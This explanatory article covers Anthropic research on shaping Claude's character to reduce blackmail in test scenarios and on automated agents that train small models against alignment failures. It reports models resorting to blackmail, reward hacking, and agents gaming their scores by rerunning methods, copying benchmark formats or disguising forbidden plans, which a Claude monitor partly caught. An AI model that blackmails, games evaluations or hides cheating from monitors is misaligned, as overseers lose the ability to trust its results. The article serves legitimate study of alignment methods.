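The quality of the examples matters a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit (last row).

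Training on documents rather than conversations can have a similar effect. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the original model treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on it playing the character of Claude.

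This is good evidence that explanations and examples of character can transfer further than a list of correct actions. It is weaker evidence that the character would survive strong optimisation. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks designed to make the model harmless, which should have helped preserve the improvement. A harder test would be to train the same model on coding tasks with checks it could cheat, and measure its behaviour before and after. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in such training.

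Later events fit that caution. Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it still attributed the security incidents of 2026 partly to alignment problems in its models. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The May and December statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets and, after their obvious first attempt had mostly failed, found a few that transferred well to a particular set of tests, whereas Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only production models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, show why a good score should be read with caution. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved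 much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

### Automated researchers that optimise safety scores

Developers can also use an optimiser to improve safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

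For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. It posted the result to a shared forum and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

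A rise from 40% to 70% is half of the possible improvement. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. If a method scored 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its ordinary average would be 0.6, but its geometric mean would be 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so part of each winning score was luck, which is why the tests the agents couldn't see matter so much. If noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and all 150 methods were equally good, the best would still look about 8 points better than average.

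| Test | What was new | Did anyone use it to choose methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks | Hidden test questions | Yes, throughout |
| Held-out benchmark | A new dataset, format or scenario | Yes, to pick which leading method went on to the last two tests |
| Petri, an automated audit | New conversations of up to five turns | No |
| Larger model | 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | No |

On the held-out benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better in almost every case, and the gains carried over to the larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. So the scores probably reflect real changes in behaviour, partly because the agents optimised a variety of benchmarks.

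Some of the tests were less independent than they sound. The held-out benchmark for power-seeking used other games from the same collection, and the one for privacy was another part of a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. Petri generated new situations, but it tested for the same failure the agents had worked on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them. If Claude models tend to miss the same kinds of deception, the researcher, the auditor and the judge may all miss them.

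The methods probably also made the models worse at following instructions, which the safety tests didn't show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone was small enough to be due to chance, but if all ten results were independent and due to chance, they would all be drops only about once in 1,000 times.

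The comparison with people is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents saw their results and tried again, while the researchers submitted their ideas only once. For three of the failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, and the researchers had no chance to fix this. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

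Some agents also tried to cheat, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and none of those methods reached the top three for its failure. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have been more difficult to catch.

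In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time the agent was optimising the model's Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The project also didn't test whether any of the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They might not, since The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results of an earlier Anthropic study of automated researchers had vanished in production.

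Another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" matters because the agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even agents that were not trying to sabotage this work could produce a convincing safety case containing errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then go ahead with a system they wrongly believed was safe.
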